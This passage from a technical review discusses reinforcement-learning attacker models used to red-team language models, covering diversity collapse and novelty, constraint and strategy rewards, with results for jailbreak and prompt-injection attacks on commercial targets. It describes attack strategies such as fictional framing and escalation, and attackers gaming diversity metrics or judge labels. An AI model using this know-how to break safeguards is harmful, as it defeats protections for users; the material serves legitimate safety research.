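The difference in success rates is also large enough to matter. If every update multiplied each opening's share of attacks by its success rate, as ideal fine-tuning on successes does, an opening that succeeded 35 percent of the time, against 21 percent for other attacks, would grow from 12 to 83 percent of attacks in seven updates. The opening actually took over more slowly, and its advantage shrank along the way.

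The evidence for reinforcement is weaker. In all 72 updates of the earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than the batch they came from, but this would happen whenever some attacks succeed more often than others, whether or not training then makes them more common. Tava also checked whether families that were overrepresented among the successes grew in the next batch. The rank correlations were near zero in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01) and higher in the three later arms (0.65, 0.49 and 0.30). Family labels may be too coarse for this test, because attacks also converge within families, but the account's central link, that training makes successful attacks more common, remains unmeasured.

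Chance successes may have contributed to the narrowing early in training. In a group of 16 attacks, a single success gets an advantage of 3.9, whereas each success gets 1.0 if half the attacks succeed. Groups with one success supplied 45 to 66 percent of the positive advantage over the first three updates of the earlier runs, but only 2 to 8 percent over the last three. The narrowing continued despite this drop, although the early chance successes could have set its direction.

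### Why diversity rose first

Success-only training can explain a small rise in variety. In the four-family example, two random attacks come from different families 70 percent of the time. One ideal round of fine-tuning on successes raises this to about 75 percent, because the rarer families are more effective and so make up a larger share of attacks after training. After five rounds, the figure is down to 43 percent. Hypothetical framing was also rare at first, so a similar shift could have made Tava's attackers more varied for a while.

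This can't account for an ADR of 1.66 after two updates. The first updates were erratic, and ADR varied far more across the three runs then (a standard deviation of 0.30) than at the end (0.03). *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes another possible mechanism. If failures dominate an update and all the sampled texts affect the weights in similar ways, training can make all of them less probable, including the successes. The probability then goes to texts that the model hadn't sampled. Only about 4 percent of attacks worked in the first three updates, so this is plausible here, but Tava didn't test it.

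### Narrowing without an edge

GRPO can also narrow a model's output when no answer is better than another. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trained a toy model that chose from a short list of outputs, three of them correct. The model ended up giving the correct answer it had preferred from the start, and when it had no preference, it settled on an arbitrary one. For two correct answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they derive

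expected change in log(p₁ / p₂) ∝ advantage × (p₁ − p₂)

The more common answer turns up in more samples, receives more of the update and pulls further ahead.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) finds instead that GRPO keeps the ratio between equally good answers constant on average, and that only random variation between batches changes it. The results differ because Lochab and colleagues treat an update as changing each answer's score in proportion to how often the model samples it, whereas Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar treat it as multiplying each answer's probability by a factor that depends on its reward. An attacker shares its weights across all prompts and fits neither description exactly. Under both, though, an attacker could collapse onto one pattern even if that pattern works no better than the others.

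Drift of this kind doesn't easily explain why Tava's attackers moved towards hypothetical framing. That framing started out rare, so drift, which favours whatever is already common, should have worked against it. Yet it had the largest share of successes at the end of all three runs, and the attacker in *Learning to Attack and Defend* also settled on fiction against a different target. The frozen arm of the later study fits less neatly, because its leading family alternated between hypothetical framing and format changes. One broad kind of attack probably wins because it has a real advantage, while chance may decide which of many similar openings wins.

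Studies of mathematical reasoning usually track token entropy. According to a summary of *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), entropy fell by 73 percent in the first twelfth of training. *STARE* (2026) attributes such drops to GRPO giving every token in an answer the same advantage. Most sampled tokens were already likely, so rewarding a successful answer mainly makes those tokens even more likely.

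*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that the clipping limits, the number of updates per batch and the variety of the training problems affect the loss of entropy in a 7-billion-parameter model. Raising the upper clipping limit from 20 to 28 percent prevented the loss, because rare tokens in successful answers could then gain more probability. Tava kept all three settings fixed, with a limit of 20 percent, up to 64 optimiser steps per batch and the same 96 requests, so any of them could have contributed without appearing among the six causes.

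The effect of training more on each batch can vary. Jin and colleagues found that more updates per batch made entropy fall faster under the usual limits. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), however, more passes over each batch made the samples more varied until training became unstable. The attackers in *Learning to Attack and Defend* kept to similar strategies even when their token entropy didn't fall.

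### Experiments that would settle the cause

Every arm of the later study used the same reward, so the evidence against the reward is indirect. Tava suggests adding a reward term for differences between attacks and checking whether ADR rises while ASR holds. *CoFiBreak* (2026) already trains a GRPO attacker with extra reward for strategies that the rest of its group neglects. But even if such a bonus restored variety, it wouldn't identify the cause of the narrowing, since it could counteract either drift or a success edge.

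A sharper test would be to shuffle the verdicts within each group before calculating the advantages. Each group would have as many winners as before, but winning would no longer depend on what the attack said. If the attacker still narrowed as much, the edge would not be needed for narrowing. If ADR stayed near 1, the link between content and success would have to be the cause of the narrowing. An attacker trained on shuffled verdicts wouldn't get better, so most of its groups would soon carry less signal than those of a normal run. The experimenter would therefore have to copy the number of winners in each group from a normal run.

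An experimenter could test whether the advantage turns a small lead into dominance by keeping the true verdicts and changing only how credit is divided among the successes. Lochab and colleagues propose a method that leaves the total advantage of the correct answers unchanged but gives more of it to the rarer ones. On one set of competition math problems, it raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points.

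The easiest check is to record how probable a fixed set of attacks is before and after each update, which would measure the step not yet measured directly. Adding a second judge with human checks, and rerunning the same attacks on another target, would help to show where the advantage comes from. The earlier runs differed so little by the end that three seeds per arm would probably be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 in final ADR. Questions about timing, such as whether patching delays the loss, would need more seeds.

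## Bonuses for prompts unlike earlier prompts

Tava's proposal to reward differences between attacks has a precedent in curiosity, an established reinforcement learning method that gives the model in training extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. This reward shrinks each time a situation recurs, so the model has to keep exploring to get it. In red-teaming, the attacker gets a novelty bonus for writing a prompt unlike its earlier ones.

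### Random prompts and new prompts

An entropy bonus also rewards variety, but it depends only on the current attacker. A prompt earns more if the current attacker was unlikely to write it, even if earlier versions wrote it many times. Suppose one attacker picks evenly among the four families in every round, while another writes only A in the first round, only B in the second, and so on. An entropy bonus favours the first attacker, because its entropy over families is as high as possible in every round and the second attacker's is zero. But the first attacker only repeats itself after the first round, so a novelty bonus favours the second, which tries a new family each round until it has tried all four.

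An entropy bonus doesn't even preserve the families at the optimum. If γ is its weight and β the weight of the KL penalty, the earlier derivation gives

p ∝ p₀^(β/(β+γ)) × e^(r/(β+γ))

Hong and colleagues set β to 0.001 and γ to 0.01. If the rewards are the success rates from the four-family example, D would still be more than 70 million times as common as C, by this report's calculation. At these weights the reference probability p₀ is raised to the power 0.09, so the reference model has almost no effect on which prompts the attacker generates most often, and garbled prompts become more likely.

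Their experiments are consistent with this. Adding only the entropy bonus slightly raised embedding diversity and the share of toxic answers but left self-BLEU diversity unchanged. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 made the prompts more varied, but much less than the novelty bonuses did.

### Curiosity-driven red-teaming

Hong and colleagues introduced novelty bonuses for attackers in 2024. For each prompt x and answer y, the attacker receives

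reward = toxicity of y − β × log(p(x) / p₀(x)) − γ × log p(x) + wording bonus + meaning bonus

The first term is a classifier's toxicity score, a probability between 0 and 1. The second and third are the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. The wording bonus is the negative of prompt x's self-BLEU score, and the meaning bonus is the negative of its cosine similarity to other prompts. Both bonuses have a weight of 1, so they count about as much as the toxicity score. The code compares x with every prompt the attacker has written since training began, including the failures, so the reference set grows with each batch.

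The attacker was GPT-2, a 2019 model with 137 million parameters. In the first task, the attacker was given the first four words of a film review and added a few more, and the target, another GPT-2, continued the text. In the second, the attacker was given three ordinary instructions and wrote a fourth. The target was either a GPT-2 trained to follow instructions or Dolly, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. All the attackers trained by reinforcement learning in this task were also penalized for gibberish. Each attacker had three runs per task and wrote 100,000 prompts per run in the first task and 40,000 in the second.

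On the film reviews, the curious attacker drew toxic answers about as often as the attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning, and its prompts were more varied. On the instructions, it drew toxic answers more often. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helps in this task because toxic answers are harder to find. Eight of the nine printed prompts that the plain attacker wrote for Dolly ask for the difference between two groups of people, in nearly the same words. The curious attacker's nine prompts are all different, although most are about sex.

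The ablations removed or changed one part of the reward at a time on the film-review task. None of the KL penalty weights tested matched the full method in both success and variety. The wording bonus alone improved both diversity measures, and combining both novelty bonuses with the entropy bonus gave the most variety without a noticeable loss of success. Raising the entropy bonus's weight to 1 made the attacker much less effective.

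These experiments use self-BLEU and embedding distance both as bonuses and as measures of success. They therefore show that an attacker can raise its diversity scores without losing effectiveness, but not that it found more attack strategies.

### A penalty on the attacker's own habits

The four-family example can show what an ideal bonus would do. Suppose the attacker can be scored on families directly, and each attack earns

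success rate of its family − λ × current share of its family

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Training shifts the attacker towards the families that earn more, which raises their shares and lowers what they earn. The shares settle when every family still in use earns the same amount, c. With λ at 1, each family's share is its success rate minus c. The four success rates add up to 1.5, so 1.5 − 4c = 1 and c is 0.125. The table gives the results for three weights, again calculated for this report.

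| λ | A | B | C | D | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 58% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 17.5% | 27.5% | 47.5% | 46% |
| 10 | 23% | 24% | 25% | 27% | 38% |

Three ideal rounds of fine-tuning on successes lead to almost the same shares as the bonus with λ = 1. The bonus keeps the shares there, whereas further rounds of fine-tuning would move the attacker towards writing only D. With the bonus, the final shares also don't depend on the starting shares, so a rare family ends up as common as an equally effective one that the attacker wrote often at first. Under a KL penalty, the rare family would stay rare. The attacker still has to write the rare family occasionally, or it never learns that the family earns reward.

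The right weight λ depends on the target. If a patch to the target halves all four success rates, λ = 1 gives the same shares that λ = 2 gave before the patch. ASR then falls to 21 percent, while the highest possible ASR is 30 percent.

### Earning the bonus without finding anything

In practice, bonuses compare wording or embeddings rather than family labels, so an attacker can make a prompt look new by rewriting it. In the example, suppose the attacker can write D in five ways that the measure treats as unrelated. With λ at 1, each version settles at a share of 20 percent and earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. C would also earn 0.4 on its first use, so the attacker gains nothing by trying it. The attacker therefore writes only D and still gets a very high diversity score.

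Novel prompts can also fail as attacks. Suppose we add 20 kinds of prompt that never work to the four families. The attacker ignores them when λ is 1, but when λ is 10 they make up 71 percent of its attacks and ASR drops to 12 percent. Because there are always more ways to fail than to succeed, a bonus that is too large mostly rewards failures.

Other prompts are garbled. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) reran the curious attacker in *DiveR-CT*, and several of the successful prompts they print contain strings of words joined by hyphens. These strings share few word sequences with earlier prompts, so they easily earn the wording bonus. The gibberish penalty evidently didn't rule them out. Hong and colleagues' own attacker sometimes sent Dolly incomplete sentences, which Dolly tended to continue instead of treating as instructions.

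An alternative is to reward the variety of the target's answers, as *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) does. Hong and colleagues used this method as a baseline. Their version adds the average distance between the embeddings of the answers to the reward. This makes sense if the developer wants to find many kinds of harm, since a rewritten prompt that draws the same answer earns nothing extra. But a target that samples its answers at random can respond to one prompt in many ways. Eight of the nine printed prompts from this attacker ask Dolly essentially the same vulgar question, and the answers differ each time, so the attacker earned the bonus for variety that came from the target.

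### A reference set that keeps growing

The meaning bonus also does little to discourage repetition once there are many earlier prompts. Zhao and colleagues treat the bonus as an average over all t earlier prompts and show that it changes by at most about 2/(t + 1) if the attacker repeats its last prompt. This limit approaches zero as t grows, so an attacker that finds one unusual prompt can keep writing it and lose almost none of the bonus.

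Suppose the set holds 100,000 prompts and a new prompt has an average similarity of 0.1 to them. After 1,000 exact copies of that prompt are added, the average rises only to 0.109. The wording bonus would catch exact copies, because the BLEU score picks out the best-matching earlier text, but both bonuses could miss a thousand paraphrases.

Zhao and colleagues compare each prompt with only its 16 nearest neighbours among the earlier prompts. Once the set of earlier prompts contains 16 copies of a prompt, another copy has only identical neighbours, so the similarity is 1 however large the set is. The bonus now decays with repetition, as a curiosity bonus should.

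When they used the full set instead of 16 neighbours in their own method, the mean distance between prompts was slightly higher (0.41 against 0.39), but the other diversity scores were lower. The attacker was rewarded for raising this average, which can rise without the prompts being more spread out.

### Constraints instead of weights

A weighted sum also rewards the attacker for turning a bad answer into a worse one. Zhao and colleagues argue that a developer gains little from the difference between a toxicity score of 0.83 and one of 0.96, especially since the classifier is imperfect. Their method, DiveR-CT, drops toxicity from the reward and makes it a condition:

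maximise novelty and entropy, less the KL penalty, subject to average toxicity ≥ threshold

The second condition is that the attacker's prompts must not be gibberish. The code enforces each condition with a penalty, which is the shortfall multiplied by a weight. The weight rises while the condition fails and falls once it holds. The developer chooses the toxicity that the attacker should reach and doesn't need to set the weights by hand.

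The main experiment used the same GPT-2 model as attacker and frozen target. Each method generated 512,000 prompts in each of three runs. To make the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the weight on toxicity in Hong and colleagues' method until its ASR matched. The Vendi score in the table is a scaled-down estimate of the effective number of different prompts, based on their embeddings. In all three diversity columns, a higher score means more varied prompts.

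| Method | ASR | Self-BLEU diversity | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 89% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Novelty bonus, toxicity weight 1 | 87% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 87% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Novelty bonus, toxicity weight 0.4 | 69% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |

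Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from having a novelty bonus at all. DiveR-CT's Vendi score is about 45 percent higher than the older method's at both levels of ASR, although the mean distance hardly changes. The condition on toxicity seems to matter more than the nearest neighbours. At an ASR of 69 percent, the condition with the full reference set scores 0.117, and the increase to 0.123 with nearest neighbours is within the margin of error. But adding nearest neighbours to the older method raised its score from 0.083 to 0.102 at an ASR between 44 and 48 percent.

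The condition applies to the average score, so failed attacks still earn the novelty bonus. At a threshold of 0.7, about three in ten attacks fail, and successes with very high scores offset them. Training therefore still rewards the attacker somewhat for drawing out the most toxic answers, but much less than a weighted sum would. When a second classifier not used in training judged the same attacks, the success rate fell far more for plain reinforcement learning than for DiveR-CT.

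Against the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, the older method's ASR fell sharply at its standard weight, as the calculation with halved success rates suggests. DiveR-CT kept its ASR because its weight adapts, but its threshold still has to be set by hand. Zhao and colleagues lowered it to 0.6 to match plain reinforcement learning. In the example with halved rates, a threshold of 46 percent would be unreachable, so the code would raise the weight to its limit and novelty would have little influence.

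The printed successes against the Llama models also cast doubt on the ASR. In the plain attacker's three printed successes against Llama 3, the model declined requests for pictures, and the classifier gave the refusals toxicity scores of 64 to 83 percent. One of DiveR-CT's successes against Llama 2 is a request for sarcasm that drew a mildly sarcastic reply. A novelty bonus can make such errors worse because it rewards the attacker for unusual text, where the classifier may be least reliable.

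### Paying only for successful prompts

A developer can stop paying for harmless novelty by giving the bonus only to attacks that work. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, use this reward with GRPO:

reward = 1 + diversity if the attack succeeds, and 0 otherwise

The diversity score ranks the attacks in a group that keep to the goal, from the one least like the others in wording and embedding, which gets the highest score, to the most typical one, which gets the lowest.

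Because failures receive no reward, less reliable families also receive the bonus less often. In the four-family example, suppose the diversity score is one minus the family's current share. The attacker then settles at 20 percent C and 80 percent D, with an ASR of 56 percent. Making the bonus arbitrarily large changes the mix to 11 percent B, 33 percent C and 56 percent D. Family A is still absent, although it works 20 percent of the time. A bonus given only for successes therefore protects well against useless prompts but does little to prevent the loss of weak families. A developer who wants to keep A would have to divide the bonus by the family's success rate, or use something other than a bonus.

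Such a reward also gives no signal until the attacker first succeeds, which is why *Jailbreak-R1* trains in stages. The developers first fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples of attacks with written-out reasoning. They then warm it up on 1,000 goals without a target, rewarding it for keeping to the goal and for writing prompts that differ from the rest of their group. The full reward applies only in the last stage, when the attacker trains on 5,000 goals against three versions of the target that the developers deliberately weakened with harmful training data, starting with the weakest.

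On HarmBench, the finished attacker succeeded on 62 percent of goals against GPT-4o and 36 percent against Claude 3.5, both 2024 models. AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest competitor, reached 49 and 25 percent. The diversity score, averaged over all eight target models, was 0.98 for the finished attacker and 0.92 for AutoDAN-Turbo.

The bonus may not have caused this variety. Guo and colleagues also trained a version without the 2,000 examples but with the warm-up and the diversity reward. Its average diversity was 0.86, below AutoDAN-Turbo's, and its average ASR was 56 percent instead of 65. The examples came from a collection of existing jailbreaks, so at least part of the final attacker's variety was in its data from the start.

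The diversity reward also compares an attack only with others from the same batch, so an attacker that produces the same varied group every time keeps earning it. In this respect it resembles an entropy bonus, except that it applies to whole prompts. Because the reward is based on ranking, the least typical attack in a group gets the top score even if all the attacks are nearly identical, and the attacker learns that a trivial change is enough.

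### Distance from the untrained attacker

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a 2026 paper from NVIDIA, tests a bonus that uses a fixed reference set. Before training, the attacker, Qwen3-8B, writes attacks for all the training prompts, and these form the set. During training, a new attack gets a larger bonus the less similar it is, on average, to those in the set. Because the set is fixed, it can't make the reward drift. But the bonus also doesn't shrink with repetition, so an attacker could switch to one style unlike its original one and keep getting the bonus indefinitely. The bonus also works against the KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from the same untrained model.

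The attacker trained on 15 goals, such as drawing insults or threats from the target, and a judge model scored its success. The researchers then tested it on new goals, mostly about unsafe code, where simple programs checked the answers. Even without the bonus, training raised average ASR from 34 to 85 percent on the training goals and from 21 to 29 percent on the new ones. A version trained against a different target reached 38 percent on the new goals.

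With one group of settings, adding the bonus slightly lowered ASR on the familiar goals and raised it on the new ones. The successful attacks also became more varied than those of the untrained model. Developers would want this result, since an attacker that relies less on a few kinds of attack should adapt better to a new goal. But when the bonus was added to the settings that had worked best without it, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded, even on familiar goals.

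Each result comes from a single run, and the two set-ups differed in the target, the judge and the length of training (one pass through the data versus three). The researchers call the collapse inexplicable and suggest that more tuning might prevent it. The size of the rewards may have contributed. The account of these runs gives 0.2 as the reward for a success, while the main text gives 1.0. If 0.2 is correct, lowering the average similarity by 0.2 added as much reward as breaking the target, because the two terms had equal weight. But that account lists the same value for the run that went well, so this can't be the whole explanation.

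GRPO may be another cause. When all the attacks in a group fail, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and GRPO scales up even small differences in novelty to a full-strength update. An attacker that starts to fail more often would receive more updates that reward only novelty, and these could make it fail even more often. Giving the bonus only to successful attacks would break this cycle, because a group of failures would produce no update. The NVIDIA experiments don't test this.

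The researchers also read attacks from the runs with the bonus, expecting them to be more creative, but couldn't identify any new features, even though the measured distance had grown.

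## Rewards for new goals and new attack strategies

A prompt's embedding reflects both its goal and its attack strategy, so two attacks that use the same strategy can be far apart. An attacker that changes the goal of a role-play from fraud to arson earns a text-based novelty bonus without having learned a new strategy.

*CoFiBreak* measures how much more a prompt's goal affects its embedding than its strategy does. A language model wrote prompts that combined 50 harmful goals with strategies from two published collections, and the researchers compared the prompts' embeddings in pairs. In one test, prompts with the same goal and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. This fell to 0.65 when only the strategy differed and to 0.35 when only the goal differed. Across both collections and two embedding models, a new goal lowered similarity 2.3 to 5.4 times as much as a new strategy did. One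 model wrote all the prompts, so the strategies may look more alike than they would if different attackers had used them.

A developer can assign the goal, so that the attacker gains nothing by changing the subject. Alternatively, the developer can measure the novelty of the attacker's strategies. *Learning to Attack and Defend* recommends this after finding that more random tokens changed only the wording.

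### Goals written by a language model

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, an OpenAI paper, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) generated attack goals in two ways. For prompt injection, they asked GPT-4 Turbo for long lists of goals, such as getting the target to add a link, answer an unrelated question or reply in an odd style. For unsafe answers, they used a language model to turn human-written attacks from a public data set into goals.

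Each goal comes with a criterion, which the code turns into a yes-or-no question about the target's answer. The reward is a judge model's probability of "yes", which Beutel and colleagues call a rule-based reward. Prompt injection needs a separate question for each goal because no general classifier can detect a failure. For example, a reply in pirate slang is wrong only if the user didn't ask for one. In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo and colleagues instead use a classifier that checks whether the attack itself matches the goal. This check doesn't require a target, but it also doesn't show whether a target would comply with the attack.

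The attacker receives the goal and a plain example attack, then writes several attacks in a row for the same goal. After each one, a message reports whether it worked and whether it was too similar to earlier ones, and asks for something different. The reward for each attack is a product:

reward = success × similarity to the example × difference from earlier attacks × brevity

The similarity factor applies only to the first attack in a sequence, and the difference factor only to later ones. Each goal has its own example, so staying close to the example makes attacks for different goals differ from one another. The brevity factor is there because the attacker had learned to add arbitrary text, which made its attacks look more diverse. Because the factors are multiplied, a failed attack can't earn a high reward by being novel.

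### Taking the topic out of the embedding

The difference factor is one minus the highest similarity to any earlier attack in the sequence. Beutel and colleagues wanted it to respond to style, so they remove the part of each embedding that the goals account for. The example attacks for all the goals in a batch span a subspace, and the code subtracts each attack's projection onto it:

style(x) = embedding(x) − projection of embedding(x) onto the goals' subspace

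Suppose two attacks have the embeddings (0.9, 0.436, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.436), where the first number represents the topic. Their cosine distance is only 0.19. If the first number is removed, the embeddings are at right angles and their distance is 1.

The separation is rough because the projection also removes the examples' own style and leaves in topic details that don't appear in any example. The comparison also covers only the current sequence, so an attacker could repeat the same five styles for every goal and still get the full reward.

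### More variety, somewhat less success

Beutel and colleagues trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. They ran each method three times, with five attacks per sequence. In the tests, each attacker wrote ten attacks for every held-out goal. The style distance in the table is the mean cosine distance after the projection.

| Method | Injection: success | Injection: style distance | Unsafe answers: success | Unsafe answers: style distance |
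|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 2% | 0.78 | 1% | 0.67 |
| Success-only reward | – | – | 96% | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus on text | – | – | 69% | 0.21 |
| Assigned goals, one attack at a time | 32% | 0.56 | 89% | 0.31 |
| Assigned goals, attacks in sequence | 42% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for style | 35% | 0.62 | 79% | 0.48 |

For unsafe answers, each addition to the method increased variety but reduced success somewhat. All three versions had higher average success and more variety than the novelty bonus on text, whose success rate had a standard deviation of 42 points between runs. The prompt injection results are less clear, because ordinary embedding distance was 0.20 or 0.21 for all three trained attackers and the style distances differ by little more than the variation between runs. The last method also scores highest on the same measure that its reward used.

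In the unsafe-answers task, the attackers mostly did not follow their goals. The target's answer matched the goal in only 15 percent of attacks by the single-attack version and 3 percent by the two sequence versions. The high success rates were measured with OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flags unsafe content of any kind. That classifier also supplied half of the success score during training, so an attack could still earn half the maximum if it produced an unsafe answer that didn't match the goal.

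Beutel and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the reward missing, one run each. The goal question alone increased diversity only a little, while the reward for similarity to the example increased it considerably. So most of the variety in this task probably came from the wording of the supplied examples, and little from pursuing different goals. Beutel and colleagues also mention, but did not test, multiplying the two halves of the success score. This would remove the incentive to ignore the goal but make successes much rarer at the start.

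### A coarse reward and a fine one

CoFiBreak also assigns goals, and adds a reward for the strategy. The attacker, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, writes 28 scripts for each goal. Each script contains all the messages, usually five, for one conversation. A judge scores the target's final answer from 0 to 1 for relevance, compliance and detail. Only scripts that score above 0.45 can earn a diversity reward.

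For the coarse reward, another judge labels every message with any of seven strategies it uses, such as gradual escalation, role-play, disguised or encoded text, and appeals to authority or emotion. If p(k) is the share of a script's labels that name strategy k, then

strategy reward = −sum over k of p(k) × log(group's average share of k) − 0.3 × entropy of p

Suppose role-play accounts for 80 percent of the labels among the group's effective scripts and escalation for 20 percent. A script that uses only escalation earns −log 0.2, or 1.61, and one that uses only role-play earns 0.22. The last term slightly favours scripts that use fewer strategies.

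Seven categories are so broad that an attacker could learn only one template for each. The fine reward is meant to prevent this. It uses concept erasure, which changes the embeddings so that no linear classifier can predict which goal a script was written for. The code then rewards a script for its distance from the most similar script in its group and from the 16 most similar scripts in recent updates. Every 20 updates, it recalculates the transformation and clears the stored scripts, so a template that the attacker dropped long ago can earn the reward again.

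### What CoFiBreak found

On AdvBench, CoFiBreak succeeded with at least one of ten scripts for 98.8 percent of goals (ASR@10) against the Llama model used in its training. SEMA, the strongest earlier attacker, reached 97.1 percent. CoFiBreak's diversity score, an embedding distance computed after erasing the goal, was 0.36, compared with 0.17 for SEMA. Four fifths of the AdvBench goals were in the training data, but on HarmBench, which wasn't used in training, both attackers reached 98.1 percent and CoFiBreak was again far more diverse.

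The same scripts also worked on some much stronger models. Against Claude Opus 4.6, CoFiBreak reached 71.0 percent on AdvBench and 52.8 percent on HarmBench, while the best competitor reached 36.0 and 40.9. Against GPT-5-mini on AdvBench, however, SEMA reached 26.9 percent and CoFiBreak 20.0.

The researchers labelled the successful HarmBench attacks using a separate catalogue of 397 fine-grained strategies, then plotted how many distinct strategies had appeared as successes accumulated. For the same number of successes, CoFiBreak had used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is better evidence of variety than embedding distance, because the catalogue played no part in the reward. Fictional settings worked most often on GPT-5-mini, while requests for step-by-step instructions worked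 most often on the other two, so an attacker limited to one of these strategies would have made some models look safer than they are.

However, the catalogue doesn't fully separate strategy from goal. One of the three entries that the paper defines is a request for suppliers of illegal goods, which describes what the attacker wants. Another is an open request for help with a crime, which involves little strategy. The researchers also didn't merge closely related entries among the 397 for the main count, so the ratio might be smaller with broader categories.

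The printed scripts are another reason for the same caution. All four examples of successful transfer present the request as part of writing a story, an essay or a research paper, develop the material over several messages, and then ask the target to put it together. Four examples are too few to show how common this outline is, but the seven training categories would not discourage it, since a single script can receive several labels.

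Tests with parts of the reward removed used 30 goals and five scripts per goal.

| Version | Success per script | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 67% | 0.26 |
| No strategy reward | 57% | 0.24 |
| No fine reward | 60% | 0.18 |
| Goal not erased | 71% | 0.22 |
| Diversity reward for failures too | 41% | 0.32 |

The clearest result is in the last row, where removing the threshold made the attacker more varied but much less effective, as the calculation with useless prompts in the previous section would suggest. The strategy reward seems to matter little for diversity, but diversity is measured here by embedding distance, which the fine reward is based on, so the comparison favours the fine reward. Counting the strategies each version uses would be a fairer test, but the paper doesn't report these counts.

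A training run costs about 24 dollars in fees for the commercial models that judge and embed the scripts, plus time on four large GPUs. Once trained, the attacker writes a script in 0.05 seconds without a judge.

### Who decides what counts as a strategy

CoFiBreak uses a fixed list of seven strategies and acknowledges that it can't add new ones. Scripts that fit none of the seven earn no strategy reward, but they made up at most 1.2 percent of the total. The greater risk is that the judge gives a new strategy an old label. If the attacker invented a new kind of deception and the judge labeled it role-play, it would earn no more than another ordinary role-play.

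*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* goes further and tells the attacker which strategy to use. It crosses 14 categories of harm with 11 styles to get 154 combinations, and the reward is

probability of the assigned category × probability of the assigned style × probability that the answer is unsafe

Four small attackers each handle a different share of the styles. Against three open models from 2024, they covered 96 to 98 percent of the combinations, compared with 74 to 80 percent for a GFlowNet without assigned styles. A combination counts as covered even if its best prompt hardly works, so these figures overstate the number of failures found. By this report's calculation, the best prompt's score averaged between 0.61 and 0.85 over all 154 combinations. An attacker like this is useful for checking a known list, but it can find no more than those 154 combinations.

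A list can also be too coarse to measure variety. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks into 35 tactics. It finds that when an attacker is trained against a fixed target, 86 percent of its attacks use the same tactic, embedding the request in a detailed narrative. This is probably collapse, but the same label could cover most of CoFiBreak's printed scripts, which the 397-entry catalogue counts as varied.

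He and colleagues avoid a fixed list by building one from the attacker's own successes. A language model describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out names and account numbers. The code embeds these descriptions and uses sparse dictionary learning, which looks for a small set of vectors such that each description is roughly a combination of a few of them. Each vector becomes one strategy in the dictionary. For a new attack, a second model grades how completely the known strategies explain it, from 0 to 1, and the reward is

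strategy reward = success × (1 − explained)

The code rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals and keeps the old entries. Once a strategy is in the dictionary, it no longer brings a reward, so the attacker can't return to it later and be rewarded again, as it could under CoFiBreak.

The results are the best evidence so far that a strategy reward helps the developer. He and colleagues added the new method to their comparison of PISmith and RL-Hammer, in which they retrained each of two models once with fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. In all four cases, training on the new method's attacks produced the most robust model. Against the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, for example, the strongest unseen attack succeeded on 2.5 percent of tasks after training on the new method's attacks, compared with 12.5 percent for PISmith's and 15 percent for RL-Hammer's. The new method also collected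 the most attacks and sampled them differently, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

### Labelling errors as rewards

CoFiBreak, *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* and He and colleagues all use a language model to recognise strategies, so its mistakes affect the reward. CoFiBreak gives the most reward to the rarest label in the group, whether or not that label is correct. Suppose 14 of its 28 scripts pass the threshold and all 14 use the same strategy, but the judge gives one of them a different label. That script gets a strategy advantage of 3.6, which the method's weight of 0.7 reduces to 2.5. If the other half of the reward were simply pass or fail, success would add an advantage of 1, so the wrong label would count for more than breaking the target. These figures are this report's calculation.

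Random errors of this kind mostly add noise, because they favour a different script each time. Systematic errors are worse, because if a certain phrase often makes the judge label a strategy that isn't there, the attacker can learn to use that phrase. CoFiBreak's judge has to quote the words that justify each label, and the code discards labels whose quotation doesn't appear in the message, which removes about 1 percent of them. This catches invented quotations but not labels that misinterpret real ones. The method of He and colleagues has a similar problem if its first model describes an old strategy in a new way and its second model fails to recognise it.

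*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* checked its results by relabelling the finished attacks with a model that took no part in training. Its method's total score fell by 2 to 10 percent, but the ranking stayed the same. The GFlowNet's reward didn't use style labels, yet its score fell by 4 to 11 percent, so there is little sign that the new attackers had learned to exploit the original labelling model. The two labelling models could still make the same mistakes, which only human labels would reveal.

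### Whether assigned variety counts as discovery

In the four-family example, an attacker that writes only D for 100 different goals succeeds on about 60 of them, so it elicits about 60 different harmful answers with one strategy. These results are useful to the developer, because a target that refuses to explain one crime may explain another. But the variety came from the list of goals, and the attacker only showed which of those goals work. Beutel and colleagues noticed this problem in their own attacks, some of which asked for different harmful content in nearly the same satirical format.

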